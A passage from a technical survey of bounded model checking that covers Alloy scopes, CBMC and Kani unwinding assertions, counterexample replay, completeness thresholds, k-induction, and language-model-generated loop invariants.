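The claim is that for any two groups, some group contains exactly the combined members of both. Alloy finds a counterexample with two groups, each with one member of its own, and no third group. If groups are mailing lists that somebody has to create, the counterexample is correct, because people can create two lists without creating the combined one. If `Group` stands for mathematical sets, the counterexample is a false alarm, because the combined set always exists and Alloy has left it out.

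The trouble comes from the word "some" in the claim. To refute the claim, Alloy looks for two groups such that *every* group differs from their union, but it can only examine the groups in the world it has built. Jackson discusses this in his book *Software Abstractions* as the problem of unbounded universal quantifiers, as a user recalls in *Is a relation total?*, another discussion on the forum. (A *universal quantifier* is the logical term for "every".)

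An obvious remedy is a *generator axiom*, a fact that forces all the missing objects to exist. Cunha points out that for sets this makes the required scope grow exponentially, because $n$ elements have $2^n$ subsets, so ten elements would need 1,024. For lists the axiom fails completely. Kuncak and Jackson (2005), in *Relational Analysis of Algebraic Datatypes*, start from the claim that any element can be added to the front of any list. Alloy refutes it with a world that contains one element and only the empty list. Raising the scope does not help, because that small world is still allowed. If the user adds the fact that every longer list exists, there must be infinitely many lists, so no finite world satisfies the description and every check passes, including a check that there is at most one element.

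#### When a finite counterexample carries over

Kuncak and Jackson worked out when a user can leave the generator axiom out and still trust the counterexamples. Write $\exists$ for "some", $\forall$ for "every" and $\mathrm{cons}(e,l,c)$ for "$c$ is the list that results from adding $e$ to the front of $l$". To refute the claim about adding elements, Alloy searches for a world that satisfies

$$\exists l\;\exists e\;\forall c\;\;\neg\,\mathrm{cons}(e,l,c)$$

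The quantifier $\forall c$ is *unbounded* because it ranges over all lists, most of which are missing from the world. A *bounded* quantifier ranges only over parts of objects that the formula has already introduced, such as the tails of a particular list. For example, to refute the claim that every non-empty list consists of an element followed by one of its own tails, Alloy needs to find a non-empty list and examine all its tails. None of these tails can be missing, because the description requires the world to contain the remainder of every non-empty list in it.

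The general result requires the description to include three facts: each non-empty list has exactly one first element and one remainder, lists with the same contents are the same list, and no list is a tail of itself. Kuncak and Jackson proved that every finite world that satisfies these facts is an exact copy of a piece of the infinite collection of lists. So if every $\forall$ over lists in the formula that Alloy tries to satisfy is bounded, a counterexample in the finite world is also a counterexample for the infinite collection. The reverse also holds, so if such a claim is false, some finite scope is large enough to refute it. But if the claim is true, a search through larger and larger scopes never ends, and no algorithm can decide all such claims. The proof is for binary trees, but the same method covers other structures, even those with cycles, if only finitely many objects are reachable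 from any one object.

According to Kuncak and Jackson, users rarely need the claims that this rule excludes, and mostly beginners write them. They do mention an expert's model of network routing, where a node adds a path only if that path is shorter than any the node could form by joining others. A more common case is a model that represents each state of a system as an object. If the designer claims that an operation is possible in every state, Alloy can produce a counterexample by leaving out the next state. Checking that an operation preserves an invariant avoids this problem, because a counterexample needs only the states before and after the operation.

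Recursively defined functions need further conditions, because a world may contain two lists but not the list that joins them. In *Automated flaw detection in algebraic specifications*, Dunets, Schellhorn and Reif (2010) set out conditions on such definitions that keep counterexamples valid, and found that their method could handle every data type in the library of KIV, a theorem prover. Nitpick, a later counterexample finder for the theorem prover Isabelle, accepts arbitrary formulas. Blanchette (2013) explains in *Relational Analysis of (Co)inductive Predicates, (Co)algebraic Datatypes, and (Co)recursive Functions* that it does this with a logic that has a third value besides true and false.

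### A function that relies on its callers

With code, the hardest condition to settle is often whether the inputs can occur. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small C function, slightly shortened here:

```c
uint32_t read_u32(const uint8_t *p) {
    return p[0] | p[1] << 8 | p[2] << 16
         | (uint32_t)p[3] << 24;
}
```

The function reads four consecutive bytes and combines them into one 32-bit number. It takes only an address and does not check that four bytes are available there. Sun and colleagues adapted the function from VibeOS, an operating system written largely by language models, and built a packet parser around it for the example.

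A packet starts with eight bytes, four that identify the format and four that give the count of numbers to follow. The parser rejects a packet if it is shorter than eight bytes or if eight plus four times the count exceeds its length. In a 20-byte packet, the count can therefore be at most 3, and the last call to `read_u32` then reads the last four bytes, 16 to 19. The parser does this calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, four times a count of $2^{30}$ would wrap round to 0, and the parser would accept the packet and read far beyond its end. So `read_u32` is safe in this program because of code in other functions.

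BMC-Agent first checks `read_u32` by itself, with the precondition that `p` is not null. The model checker returns a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four bytes, so that reading `p[3]` goes outside them. No caller in the program passes such an address. BMC-Agent therefore strengthens the precondition to say that four bytes at `p` must be readable, and the check passes. The requirement now falls on the callers, and BMC-Agent has to check that each of them meets it. (A precondition that excluded inputs the callers do supply would hide a fault instead.)

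The missing check in `read_u32` is a latent bug, in the sense that Sun and colleagues use to distinguish latent bugs from active ones. No call from the parser currently reads outside the packet, provided that the packet is as long as the parser was told. The bug would become active if somebody later used `read_u32` on the last two bytes of a packet, even if the function itself had not changed.

Whether the counterexample is a real fault therefore depends on who may call `read_u32`. If the programmer had declared the function `static`, which in C normally confines calls to the same source file, a reviewer could read every call and dismiss the counterexample for the current version. Here, code outside the program can call the function, so nobody can list all its callers. If an attacker could choose the address, for instance through a request to the operating system, the missing check would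 already be a security hole.

Calling a function faulty whenever some caller could misuse it would be too strict, though, because even C's standard `memcpy` would then be faulty. A C function that receives an address cannot determine how many bytes are available there. The programmer can add a length argument, but the function cannot check that the length is correct. The parser has such an argument, and it still reads outside the packet if a caller overstates the length.

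It is more useful to judge a function by the requirements its documentation places on callers. If the documentation requires `p` to point to four readable bytes, then a caller that supplies three is at fault. The source of `read_u32` contains no such documentation, so the next programmer has no warning. The omission is worth reporting and easy to correct, but it would be wrong to report it as a crash in the current program. Sun and colleagues find that language models often write functions that are safe only because their callers happen to make the necessary checks. A tool for such code needs to report which callers it assumes, or its users cannot tell latent faults from active ones.

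### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample for a program contains concrete values, so a programmer can often compile the program and run it on those values, which is called *replay*. BMC-Agent uses replay after two other tests, which deal with the stubs and the callers.

First, BMC-Agent replaces the stubs with the real functions, fixes the inputs at the values in the counterexample, and reruns the model checker. If the violation disappears, it depended on a stub returning something the real function would not.

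Next, BMC-Agent works upwards through the callers. For each one, it asserts that the caller can never pass the values in question, then uses the model checker to search for a run in which the caller does. Because BMC-Agent tests each link separately, a chain of possible links may still be impossible as a whole. For example, if one function passes on a short buffer only in test mode, and the next calls `read_u32` only outside test mode, each link is possible but no single run uses both.

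Replay closes this gap because it executes the whole chain in one run. A language model writes a program that calls the topmost function in the chain, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. BMC-Agent requires a fault at run time and does not rely on the language model's judgment. It counts the fault only if it happens during or after the call to the function under test, because a crash in the set-up code would not show that the counterexample is real.

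A successful replay is strong evidence that the encoding modeled the language correctly and that the compiled code can fail. It doesn't show whether the real system permits that sequence of calls. For example, a test program might use a device driver before starting the device. Replay also doesn't show who may call a function. Anyone can write a program that passes three bytes to `read_u32`, and the function will read a fourth every time, but this doesn't show whether the function is faulty.

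An unsuccessful replay is harder to interpret. In the buffer example with $n = 9$, the program finishes normally if the byte just past the array happens to be unused. Programmers therefore often replay with a *sanitizer*, a compiler feature that adds checks to the program to report errors such as illegal memory accesses as they happen.

Signed integer overflow causes a similar difficulty. According to the C coding rules of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a compiler may generate code that lets the number wrap round, stops the program, or assumes that overflow never happens. It may even treat two variables in the same program differently. A replay that shows no failure may therefore reflect how one compiler handled the overflow, and the next version could handle it differently.

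The test program also controls only part of the system's state, and BMC-Agent runs it on the machine that does the analysis, not on the hardware the code is meant for. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the test can therefore miss real bugs. As a last step, BMC-Agent applies fixed rules and then asks a language model whether the situation is realistic, for instance whether it requires an impossible hardware state. The model's answer is a judgement, and it may accept an unrealistic situation or reject a realistic one.

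### The asymmetry restated

When a tool checks code, raising the loop bound cannot remove a counterexample, because the tool still searches the run that violates the property. If the tool finds no violation, allowing one more iteration may still reveal one.

A counterexample and a clean result depend equally on the harness, the stubs, the encoding and the property, but a mistake in any of these is easier to discover from a counterexample. If a stub returns a packet length that the real function never would, a programmer can see that length in the trace and question it. A clean result has no trace, so it can't reveal that the harness excludes a length that does occur. A counterexample proves that the encoded system can violate the property, and it gives people a specific run to test against the real system.

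## What a result without counterexamples covers

A clean result gives a programmer nothing to replay, so its value depends on exactly what it claims. The claim is that for every input the preconditions permit, and every run within the bound, the stated property holds in the encoded system. In the notation used for the buffer loop, an unsatisfiable formula means that

$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\;\rightarrow\;P(s_0)\wedge\cdots\wedge P(s_k)$$

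is true for every choice of the states $s_0$ to $s_k$, where $\rightarrow$ means "implies".

Suppose that checking `fill` again with up to eight executions of the loop body finds no counterexample. The permitted inputs are 0 to 10, so the result does not cover a call with 11. The property concerns only array indexes, so `fill` could write the wrong letter and still pass. The bound excludes any ninth write. The encoding adds limits that differ between tools. According to *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a successful Kani run assumes a program without threads and does not cover some of Rust's rules about pointers that refer to the same memory.

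Inside those limits, "every" is literal. The checker takes no sample, and the result has no error rate.

### A solver against a million random tests

The tutorial in Kani's *Getting started* has a function, `estimate_size`, that takes a 32-bit number and crashes on exactly one value, 1023. There are $2^{32}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. If a tester draws a million of them at random, the probability of hitting 1023 at least once is

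$$1-\left(1-2^{-32}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00023$$

or about 0.02 percent. An even chance would take about three billion tests. A million passing tests are therefore almost no evidence against this fault, because they would pass 99.98 percent of the time with the fault present. Kani is certain to find it, and in the tutorial the solver took about a millisecond. It does not try the values one by one. The crash lies behind the conditions that `x` is below 1024 and above 1022, and the solver only has to find a number that meets both.

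A tester could run all 4.3 billion cases for a single 32-bit input. Two such inputs have $2^{64}$ combinations, which would take more than 580 years to run at a billion per second.

Uniform random sampling is a weak form of testing, however. Libraries for randomised tests often favour edge cases such as zero and the largest integer, according to Kani's *Comparison with other tools*. *Fuzzers*, programs that generate test inputs automatically, can use feedback about which parts of the code each input reached. Delmas and colleagues compared Kani with a fuzzer on s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the network protocol QUIC. One of its functions works out how many bytes of data fit into a message. This is easy to get wrong because the message also contains its own length, and a larger length takes more bytes to write. The fuzzer ran the function 16,777,216 times in just over ten minutes and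 found no failures. Kani found one in 20 seconds, near the point where the length starts to need two bytes instead of one.

In another function of the same library, Kani found a fault in 2.8 seconds and a fuzzer found it in under a minute. Delmas and colleagues develop Kani and chose which cases to present, so the examples show that a checker can far outperform a fuzzer, but not how often it does.

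Tests still have an advantage with large inputs. A fuzzer can easily feed a parser thousands of characters. Kani often performs poorly on parsers, according to Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds*, because many fail only on inputs longer than 10 to 20 characters. A clean result for strings of up to ten characters rules out even rare failures within that limit, but it would miss a common fault that first appears at 30 characters.

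### Runs that go past the bound

In the buffer example, the unwinding assertion comes after the eighth copy of the loop body and checks that the loop condition `i < n` is false. At that point `i` is 8, so the assertion fails for $n = 9$ and $n = 10$, and CBMC names the loop in its list of failures.

This failure shows only that some permitted input produces a run longer than the search covered. It is not yet evidence of a fault in `fill`, because the same assertion would fail even if the array had ten elements and the program were therefore safe. The user then raises the bound by one, and CBMC finds the write to index 8.

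Suppose the programmer repairs `fill` by adding one line at the start:

```c
if (n > 8) n = 8;
```

The loop now ends after at most eight executions, so the unwinding assertion passes at the old bound and the clean result covers every run. The programmer can delete the precondition that `n` is at most 10, because the new line reduces any number above 8 to 8. Changing the precondition to `n <= 8` would also make the assertion pass, but `fill` would still write past the array if a caller passed 9.

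A failed unwinding assertion can also leave the other checks undecided. In the tutorial on loops, Kani checks a function that clears the start of an array, with the bound deliberately set to 1. Kani reports that the unwinding assertion failed and that the other 66 checks are "undetermined". At a bound of 11, the assertion passes and Kani finds that the loop writes one element too many.

#### With the assertion switched off

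Without the unwinding assertion, CBMC drops the runs that would continue past the last unrolled copy of the loop. *CBMC Algorithm*, a page of course notes from DePaul University, shows that the statement `assume(false)` follows a final test of the loop condition. No run can satisfy that statement, so CBMC doesn't check the dropped runs for errors after that point.

If the loop bound is too small, the code after the loop can go unchecked. The CProver manual has a program that runs a loop 10,000 times and then executes `assert(0)`, which always fails. With a small bound and no unwinding assertion, CBMC examines no execution that reaches `assert(0)`, so it can report success even though the program fails on every run.

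CBMC also has a `--partial-loops` option, which lets a run leave the loop early and continue with the code after it. This exposes the `assert(0)`, but it can also cause false alarms by producing runs that are impossible in the real program.

When Kroening and colleagues described CBMC in 2023, users had to request unwinding assertions. Since version 6.0, CBMC has added them by default, unless the user passes `--no-unwinding-assertions`, according to Debian Linux's manual page, *CBMC(1)*. CBMC also prints a warning if somebody sets a bound without them, according to the page on unsound options in its CProver manual. Unwinding failures appear without any extra option in Kani's tutorial and in an example in the ESBMC usage notes, though the ESBMC notes are undated and may not match the current version.

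When unwinding assertions are on, the message "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" therefore covers every run that the harness permits. If they are off, it covers only runs that stay within the bound and the opening part of longer runs. To tell which case applies, a reader needs the CBMC version and the command line as well as the message.

### What a deeper search costs

When an unwinding assertion fails, the obvious response is to raise the bound. A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology measured what this costs. Frânculescu (2026), in *Exploring The Relationship Between Unwind Bound and Model Checking Complexity in CBMC*, ran version 6.8.0 on six small programs. The table gives the times for two sorting programs, and the number of clauses, the individual constraints in the solver's formula, for one of them:

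| Bound | Bubble sort, seconds | Merge sort, seconds | Merge sort, clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 273,610 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 3.95 | 1,256,265 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 41.88 | 5,404,100 |
| 50 | 6.47 | 3,081.84 | 36,616,727 |
| 100 | 32.58 | timed out | none reported |

Frânculescu calls the growth for merge sort exponential, but the size of the formula grows roughly with the square of the bound. The solving time grows much faster. When the bound rose from 20 to 50, the formula became about seven times as large and the check took about 74 times as long.

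The merge sort figures may describe a different program, which converts one kind of linked list into another. Both programs are listed with exactly the same numbers of variables and clauses at bounds of 5, 10 and 20, which is unlikely for two different programs. The bubble sort figures do not have this problem.

The other programs show that the bound's effect on formula size depends on the code's structure. Two floating-point programs had no loops to unroll, so their formulas stayed the same size at every bound. For binary search, the formula grew in proportion to the bound. CBMC made as many copies of the loop as the bound allowed, even though binary search needs only about seven steps for a hundred elements.

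Sometimes a user knows a sufficient bound, but checking up to it takes too long. Delmas and colleagues give the example of a function from Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines. The function computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers by Euclid's method, which repeatedly replaces the pair $(a, b)$ with $(b, a \bmod b)$ until $b$ is 0. No pair of 64-bit inputs needs more than 93 rounds, so a bound of 94 covers every run. The loop body is only three short assignments, yet Kani did not finish within an hour.

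#### How deep a real fault can lie

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a deep fault in Amazon's database service DynamoDB. An engineer used TLA+, a language for designs of concurrent systems, to describe how DynamoDB copies data between servers, and then ran the TLA+ model checker, TLC. TLC found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could cause data loss. The shortest such sequence had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had not found the fault.

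TLC's usual search has no depth limit. It lists the reachable states one by one, starting with those closest to the initial state, and stops when no new ones appear. To keep that list finite, the engineer has to limit things like the number of servers, much as an Alloy user sets a scope. A bounded checker given the same description and a limit of 34 steps would have reported no counterexample.

The small scope hypothesis gives little reason to expect short counterexamples, because it concerns how many objects a counterexample needs, and even a few servers can fail and recover in a long sequence. A single step in a TLA+ description, such as a server receiving a message, may also correspond to thousands of instructions in code. Some faults appear only after many more steps, such as a counter overflowing after two billion iterations.

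### Properties that no finite run can refute

Searching to a greater depth is never enough on its own to settle a liveness property, such as the requirement that every request is eventually answered. A request that is still unanswered after 35 steps may be answered at step 36.

It can describe some infinite runs with finitely many states. A *lasso* is a run that goes through the states $s_0$ to $s_k$ and then returns to one of them, from where it repeats the same steps forever. The name comes from its shape, a length of rope that ends in a loop. To refute the claim that $p$ eventually becomes true, Biere and colleagues search for a lasso on which $p$ is always false:

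$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\bigl(T(s_k,s_0)\vee\cdots\vee T(s_k,s_k)\bigr)\wedge\neg p(s_0)\wedge\cdots\wedge\neg p(s_k)$$

The bracket requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one, or to itself.

Their example has two processes, A and B, that share a resource. Each waits until the other is outside, enters, and leaves again. The safety property that A and B are never inside together holds, but the liveness property that A eventually enters fails, because B can keep entering and leaving forever while A waits. Both processes start outside, and the system returns to that state each time B leaves, so the lasso has only two states.

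Whether this is a real fault depends on the scheduler, the part of the system that decides which process runs next. If the scheduler guarantees every waiting process a turn, the counterexample is a false alarm, and the user has to add that guarantee as an assumption. Many liveness checks are useless without such a *fairness* assumption.

In a system with finitely many states, a checker only needs to search for lassos. Suppose there are $N$ states and some infinite run never makes $p$ true. Some state must occur twice among the first $N+1$ states of that run. Following the run to the second occurrence and then forever repeating the steps between the two occurrences gives a lasso on which $p$ is never true. So if the property fails, the checker will find a counterexample once the bound is large enough.

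If the search finds no lasso up to $k$, a longer one may still exist. But a bounded search can also prove that $p$ eventually becomes true, by showing that every run of $k$ steps reaches a state where $p$ holds. Biere and colleagues suggest running both searches with increasing $k$. In a finite system, one of them must eventually succeed, although the $k$ required may be impractically large. An unwinding assertion is a check of the second kind, where $p$ is "the loop has ended". When it passes for the repaired `fill`, it proves that the loop ends for every input.

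### Growing data and termination

The argument about repeated states fails if the data can grow without limit. Take this Python loop:

```python
x = 0
while x != -1:
    x = x + 1
```

Python's integers have no maximum, so `x` takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on and never reaches −1. The loop never ends, but no state occurs twice, so there is no lasso at any bound. A bounded search also cannot show that every run ends within $k$ steps, so both searches would continue forever without an answer.

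If a loop only adds 1 to a 32-bit unsigned counter and never exits, the counter returns to 0 after 4,294,967,296 steps. The states then repeat, so a lasso exists, but no solver could handle a formula with that many copies of the loop.

A different kind of argument proves that the loop in the Python example never ends. The loop starts in a state where `x` is at least 0, the loop condition is true in every such state, and adding 1 leads to another such state. A set of states with these properties is called a *recurrent set*. ESBMC's documentation lists recurrent sets as its method for showing that a loop does not halt. Checking a proposed set requires examining only a single step of the loop, but a person or program has to find the set first.

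No method can do this for every program. A 1936 result by Alan Turing implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always correctly determined whether program `p` halts on input `x`. Someone could then write a program that takes the text of a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if it is no. This program would halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt on it, so `halts` cannot exist.

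The proof relies on programs that can use unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so in principle an algorithm could run it until it stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte has $2^{8192}$ possible contents, so this could take too long to be practical.

Termination is still easy to prove for many individual programs. In Euclid's method, each round replaces $b$ with $a \bmod b$, which is smaller than $b$ and never negative. A whole number cannot shrink forever without going below zero, so the loop ends for inputs of any size. A quantity used this way is called a *ranking function*. Kani lets the programmer state one in a `loop_decreases` clause and checks that each iteration reduces it. Delmas and colleagues write that Kani does not check termination for recursive functions and leaves it to the user.

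Termination matters even to someone who only wants to check safety properties. A sorting function that never returns satisfies any assertion about its result, because it never returns an unsorted list. Unwinding assertions catch this, since an endless loop violates them at every bound, but the user cannot tell from the failures whether the loop is endless or just long. CBMC makes an exception for the empty loop `while(1){}`. The options on Debian's manual page imply that by default CBMC replaces such a loop with an assumption of `false`, which drops every run that reaches it. This hides no violations in later code, since that code could not have run anyway, but CBMC can still report a clean result for a program that hangs there.

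### Time in Alloy 6

Earlier versions of Alloy had no built-in notion of time, and users had to model states as ordinary objects. In Alloy 6, the keyword `var` marks what can change, and a world is an infinite run in the form of a lasso. By default, Alloy considers lassos of up to ten steps. Here is a small description of jobs that a system has to finish:

```alloy
sig Job {}
var sig Done in Job {}

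pred finishOne { some j: Job - Done | Done' = Done + j }
pred idle { Done' = Done }

fact Behaviour {
  no Done
  always (finishOne or idle)
}

check { eventually Done = Job } for 3 but 1..10 steps
```

`Done` is the set of finished jobs, and `Done'` is that set after the next step. `Done` starts empty, and at each step the system either finishes a job or does nothing. The claim is that all jobs eventually finish. Alloy refutes it with a single-state lasso in which there is one job and the system does nothing forever.

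Deleting `idle` to repair the model makes matters worse. Every step must then finish a job, so no job is left after at most three steps. Alloy accepts only infinite runs, so no run satisfies the description and all checks pass, even those for false claims. A better repair is to add `Done = Job` to `idle`, so that the system can idle only when all the jobs are done. The claim then holds, on the assumption that the system never pauses while work remains.

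The limit on steps can still exclude worlds from the check. In the repaired description, a run with twelve jobs goes through thirteen different states before it can repeat one. If a user raises the scope to twelve jobs but keeps the limit of ten steps, Alloy examines no world with more than nine jobs. Alloy has no counterpart to the unwinding assertion that would report this. The user can detect the problem with a `run` command for exactly twelve jobs, which will find no world.

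Alloy 6 also accepts `1.. steps`, with no upper limit. It then passes the problem to a separate model checker that can examine runs of any length. The scope still limits the number of jobs.

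## How a bounded check can be turned into a full proof

If the bound is large enough, a check that finds no violation proves the property for runs of every length. In *Computational challenges in bounded model checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) call any such bound a completeness threshold, even if a smaller bound would also work. Every system with finitely many states has a completeness threshold.

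Finding the smallest sufficient bound is at least as hard as deciding whether the property is true, so there is little point in looking for it. If the property is true, that bound is 0, because there is no violation to find; otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample, which is 9 for the faulty version of `fill`. Clarke and colleagues look instead for a larger number that depends on how the system's states are connected.

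### How far apart states can be

The *diameter* of a system is the greatest distance between two reachable states, counted in steps along the shortest path from one to the other. If a run can reach a state that violates a safety property, the shortest path to that state from an initial state is no longer than the diameter, so a search to that depth will find it. The search only needs to be deep enough to cover distances from initial states. In `fill`, with `n` at most 10, every reachable state of the loop is at most 10 steps from the start, so a bound of 10 is enough to check any safety property of the loop.

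Computing the diameter is hard. To show that it is at most $k$, a tool must prove that *every* state reachable in $k+1$ steps can also be reached by *some* shorter path. A SAT solver only determines whether some solution exists, so this proof needs a more expressive kind of formula and a different solver.

The longest path without a repeated state is easier to test for. The solver looks for a run of $k$ steps in which all the states differ:

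$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\bigwedge_{0\le i<j\le k} s_i\neq s_j$$

The last part of the formula requires every pair of states to be different. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every run of $k$ steps visits some state twice. Removing the steps between the two visits gives a shorter path to the same final state, so every reachable state can be reached in fewer than $k$ steps. Comparing every pair takes 5,050 comparisons for $k=100$, and the number grows with the square of $k$. Clarke and colleagues give an encoding whose size grows only slightly faster than $k$.

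But the longest such path can be far longer than the diameter. If a system has $N$ states and every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but a path can visit all the states before it repeats one, which takes $N-1$ steps. *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, by Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, illustrates this with five states, where the diameter is 1 and the longest path has 4 steps. Suppose a program repeatedly reads a 32-bit sensor and remembers only the latest reading. Any reading can follow any other, so a bound of 1 is enough, but the test for repeated states would not show this until $k$ reached $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion.

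### Counters

The diameter is often just as large. A 32-bit counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step needs $2^{32}-1$ steps to reach its largest value. No shorter path exists, so both measures give the same number. A formula for a search that deep would need 32 variables for each copy of the counter, or about 137 billion for the counter alone. A second counter that advances each time the first wraps around would raise the threshold to about $2^{64}$.

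Clarke and colleagues identify counters as the main reason hardware circuits have extremely long paths without repeated states. Circuits without counters are much easier to check. In one set of hardware components they cite, about a quarter had a diameter below 20.

They also proved that the worst-case running time is *doubly exponential* in the number of bits of memory, $v$. A system with $v$ bits can have $2^v$ states, so the threshold can be exponential in $v$. The formula then has exponentially many variables, and solving it can take time exponential in the number of variables, for a total of roughly $2^{2^v}$. Other model checking algorithms are only singly exponential in $v$.

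The difference arises because a SAT solver keeps no record of the states it has visited. Suppose a system passes through a chain of 30 forks, going left or right at each one, and the two branches meet again before the next fork. The chain has 91 states, and an algorithm that marks visited states examines each one once or twice. But there are more than a billion paths through the chain, and in the worst case a SAT solver searches them all. Clarke and colleagues tried making a solver record visited states, which removes the extra exponential in theory, but in their experiments it was slower than the ordinary method.

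This result matters a great deal to someone who wants a proof, but less to someone looking for faults, who can stop searching at the first one, however large the threshold is.

### Thresholds for scopes

Alloy's scope limits objects instead of steps, and a small model theorem plays the part of a completeness threshold. Here is a description for which it is easy to prove one:

```alloy
sig Person { above: set Person }

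fact {
  all a: Person | a not in a.above
  all a, b, c: Person |
    (b in a.above and c in b.above) implies c in a.above
}

check {
  no a, b: Person | b in a.above and a in b.above
} for 2
```

The facts are that nobody is above themselves, and that anyone above your superior is also above you. The claim is that no two people are above each other. A counterexample of any size would have to contain two people who are above each other. Those two would still be a counterexample if everyone else were removed, because the facts only restrict the people present and don't require anyone else to exist. So if Alloy finds no counterexample in a scope of two, the claim holds for any number of people.

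The argument fails for the rings of nodes discussed earlier, because deleting one node from a ring leaves the node before it without a successor. A ring of seven nodes therefore does not contain a smaller counterexample.

Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines a theorem that gives thresholds for only some kinds of object in some formulas. It is meant for systems that are *data-independent* in some type, which roughly means that they store and pass on values of that type without using their contents. If a model of a mail server treats letters this way, the theorem could give a sufficient number of letters to check, but the user would still rely on the small scope hypothesis for the number of servers.

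### Induction over several steps

A proof by induction does not need a threshold, because it shows that the property holds at the start and that no step can break it. The second part is often false even when the property is true, because it covers every state in which the property holds, including states the system never reaches.

*k-induction*, which Sheeran and others proposed, makes that check easier to pass by assuming that the property has held for $k$ states in a row. The solver checks two formulas. The *base case* is an ordinary bounded check of the first $k$ states:

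$$I(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge T(s_{k-2},s_{k-1})\wedge\bigl(\neg P(s_0)\vee\cdots\vee\neg P(s_{k-1})\bigr)$$

The *inductive step* looks for $k$ consecutive good states followed by a bad one:

$$P(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge P(s_1)\wedge\cdots\wedge P(s_{k-1})\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\wedge\neg P(s_k)$$

If both are unsatisfiable, the property holds in every run of any length. The base case covers states 0 to $k-1$, the inductive step then covers state $k$, and repeating that step covers state $k+1$ and so on. With $k=1$ this is ordinary induction.

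The inductive step leaves out $I$, so its run may start in any state. A solution to it is therefore no evidence of a fault, and may only mean that $k$ is too small.

For example, a system might start in state 0 and alternate between 0 and 1. It also has a state 2 that leads to a state 3, but nothing leads to 2. The property is that the system is never in state 3. With $k=1$ the inductive step fails, because 2 is a good state and its successor is bad. With $k=2$ a counterexample to that step would also need a good state that leads to 2. No such state exists, so the proof succeeds.

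#### A property that k-induction cannot reach

Larger values of $k$ do not always help. Take this loop:

```c
unsigned x = 0;
while (1) {
    assert(x != 7);
    x = x + 2;
}
```

The assertion never fails, because `x` is always even. The base case passes at every $k$. For the inductive step, however, the solver can begin with an odd number:

| $k$ | Good states | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
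| 2 | 3, 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4294967295, 1, 3, 5 | 7 |

In the last row, `x` starts at the largest 32-bit number and wraps round to 1. The solver can keep adding earlier odd numbers to its path until it has used all of them except 7. The inductive step first succeeds at $k=2^{31}$, about 2.1 billion, where the formula would be far too large to solve. If `x` were a mathematical integer with no lowest value, the step would fail at every $k$. Clarke and colleagues note that, in general, k-induction may need a $k$ as large as the completeness threshold.

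Strengthening the property from "`x` is not 7" to "`x` is even and `x` is not 7" makes it provable by ordinary induction. The initial value 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, including when the sum wraps around, because $2^{32}$ is even. Since 7 is odd, `x` never equals 7.

"`x` is even" is a loop invariant. In general, a statement $J$ proves a property $P$ if three conditions hold:

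- It is true at the start: $I(s)\rightarrow J(s)$.
- Every step preserves it: $J(s)\wedge T(s,s')\rightarrow J(s')$.
- It implies the property: $J(s)\rightarrow P(s)$.

Each condition involves at most one step, so the size of the check does not depend on how many times the loop runs. Finding $J$ is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every program.

#### Letting the solver look for the invariant

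Some methods extract invariants from failed searches for a counterexample. Kenneth McMillan's method uses *interpolation*. When a bounded check finds no violation, the solver's proof of unsatisfiability shows why the states reachable in one step cannot lead to a violation within the remaining steps. The tool uses this proof to compute an *interpolant*, a formula that is true of all those states and usually of many others, but of none that could lead to a violation within the remaining steps. The tool then repeats the search from this larger set. If the set stops growing, it is an invariant. In McMillan's experiments, according to Clarke and colleagues, this always happened before the search reached the completeness threshold. *IC3*, which Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, works without unrolling the program. It looks for a state one step before a violation, such as `x` = 5 in the example,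 and checks whether the system can reach it. If not, it rules out that state along with as many similar states as a one-step check allows. For 5, it may find that it can rule out every number whose lowest bit is 1, which means that `x` is always even.

### Language models as a source of invariants

A programmer who sees the loop above will suggest the invariant "`x` is even" without any search. Researchers have tried to get similar suggestions from language models. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of that tool's development, describes invariants as the key bottleneck for k-induction on complex loops.

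*LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that a language model often gives all the parts of an invariant across several answers, even when no single answer is complete. The paper's system, LaM4Inv, splits the answers into single conditions and uses a bounded model checker to discard those that fail in an early iteration of the loop. It combines the remaining conditions into new candidates, and an SMT solver checks whether any of them is a real invariant. *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling* (Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that replaces each loop with invariants that a language model proposed and a theorem prover confirmed, so the bounded checker has no loops to unroll. The tool verified some programs that two established verifiers, SeaHorn and VeriAbs, could not.

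*Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification* (2024) also reports that models are better at producing the parts of an invariant than the whole invariant. Its tool, Loopy, collects many guesses and assumes them all together. It drops any guess that the checker cannot confirm and repeats this until all the remaining guesses hold. The guesses are tested together because some are preserved only when others are assumed. If a loop adds `y` to `x`, then "`x` is at least 0" is not preserved by itself, since `y` might be negative, but it is preserved if "`y` is at least 0" is also assumed.

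#### VerIbMC

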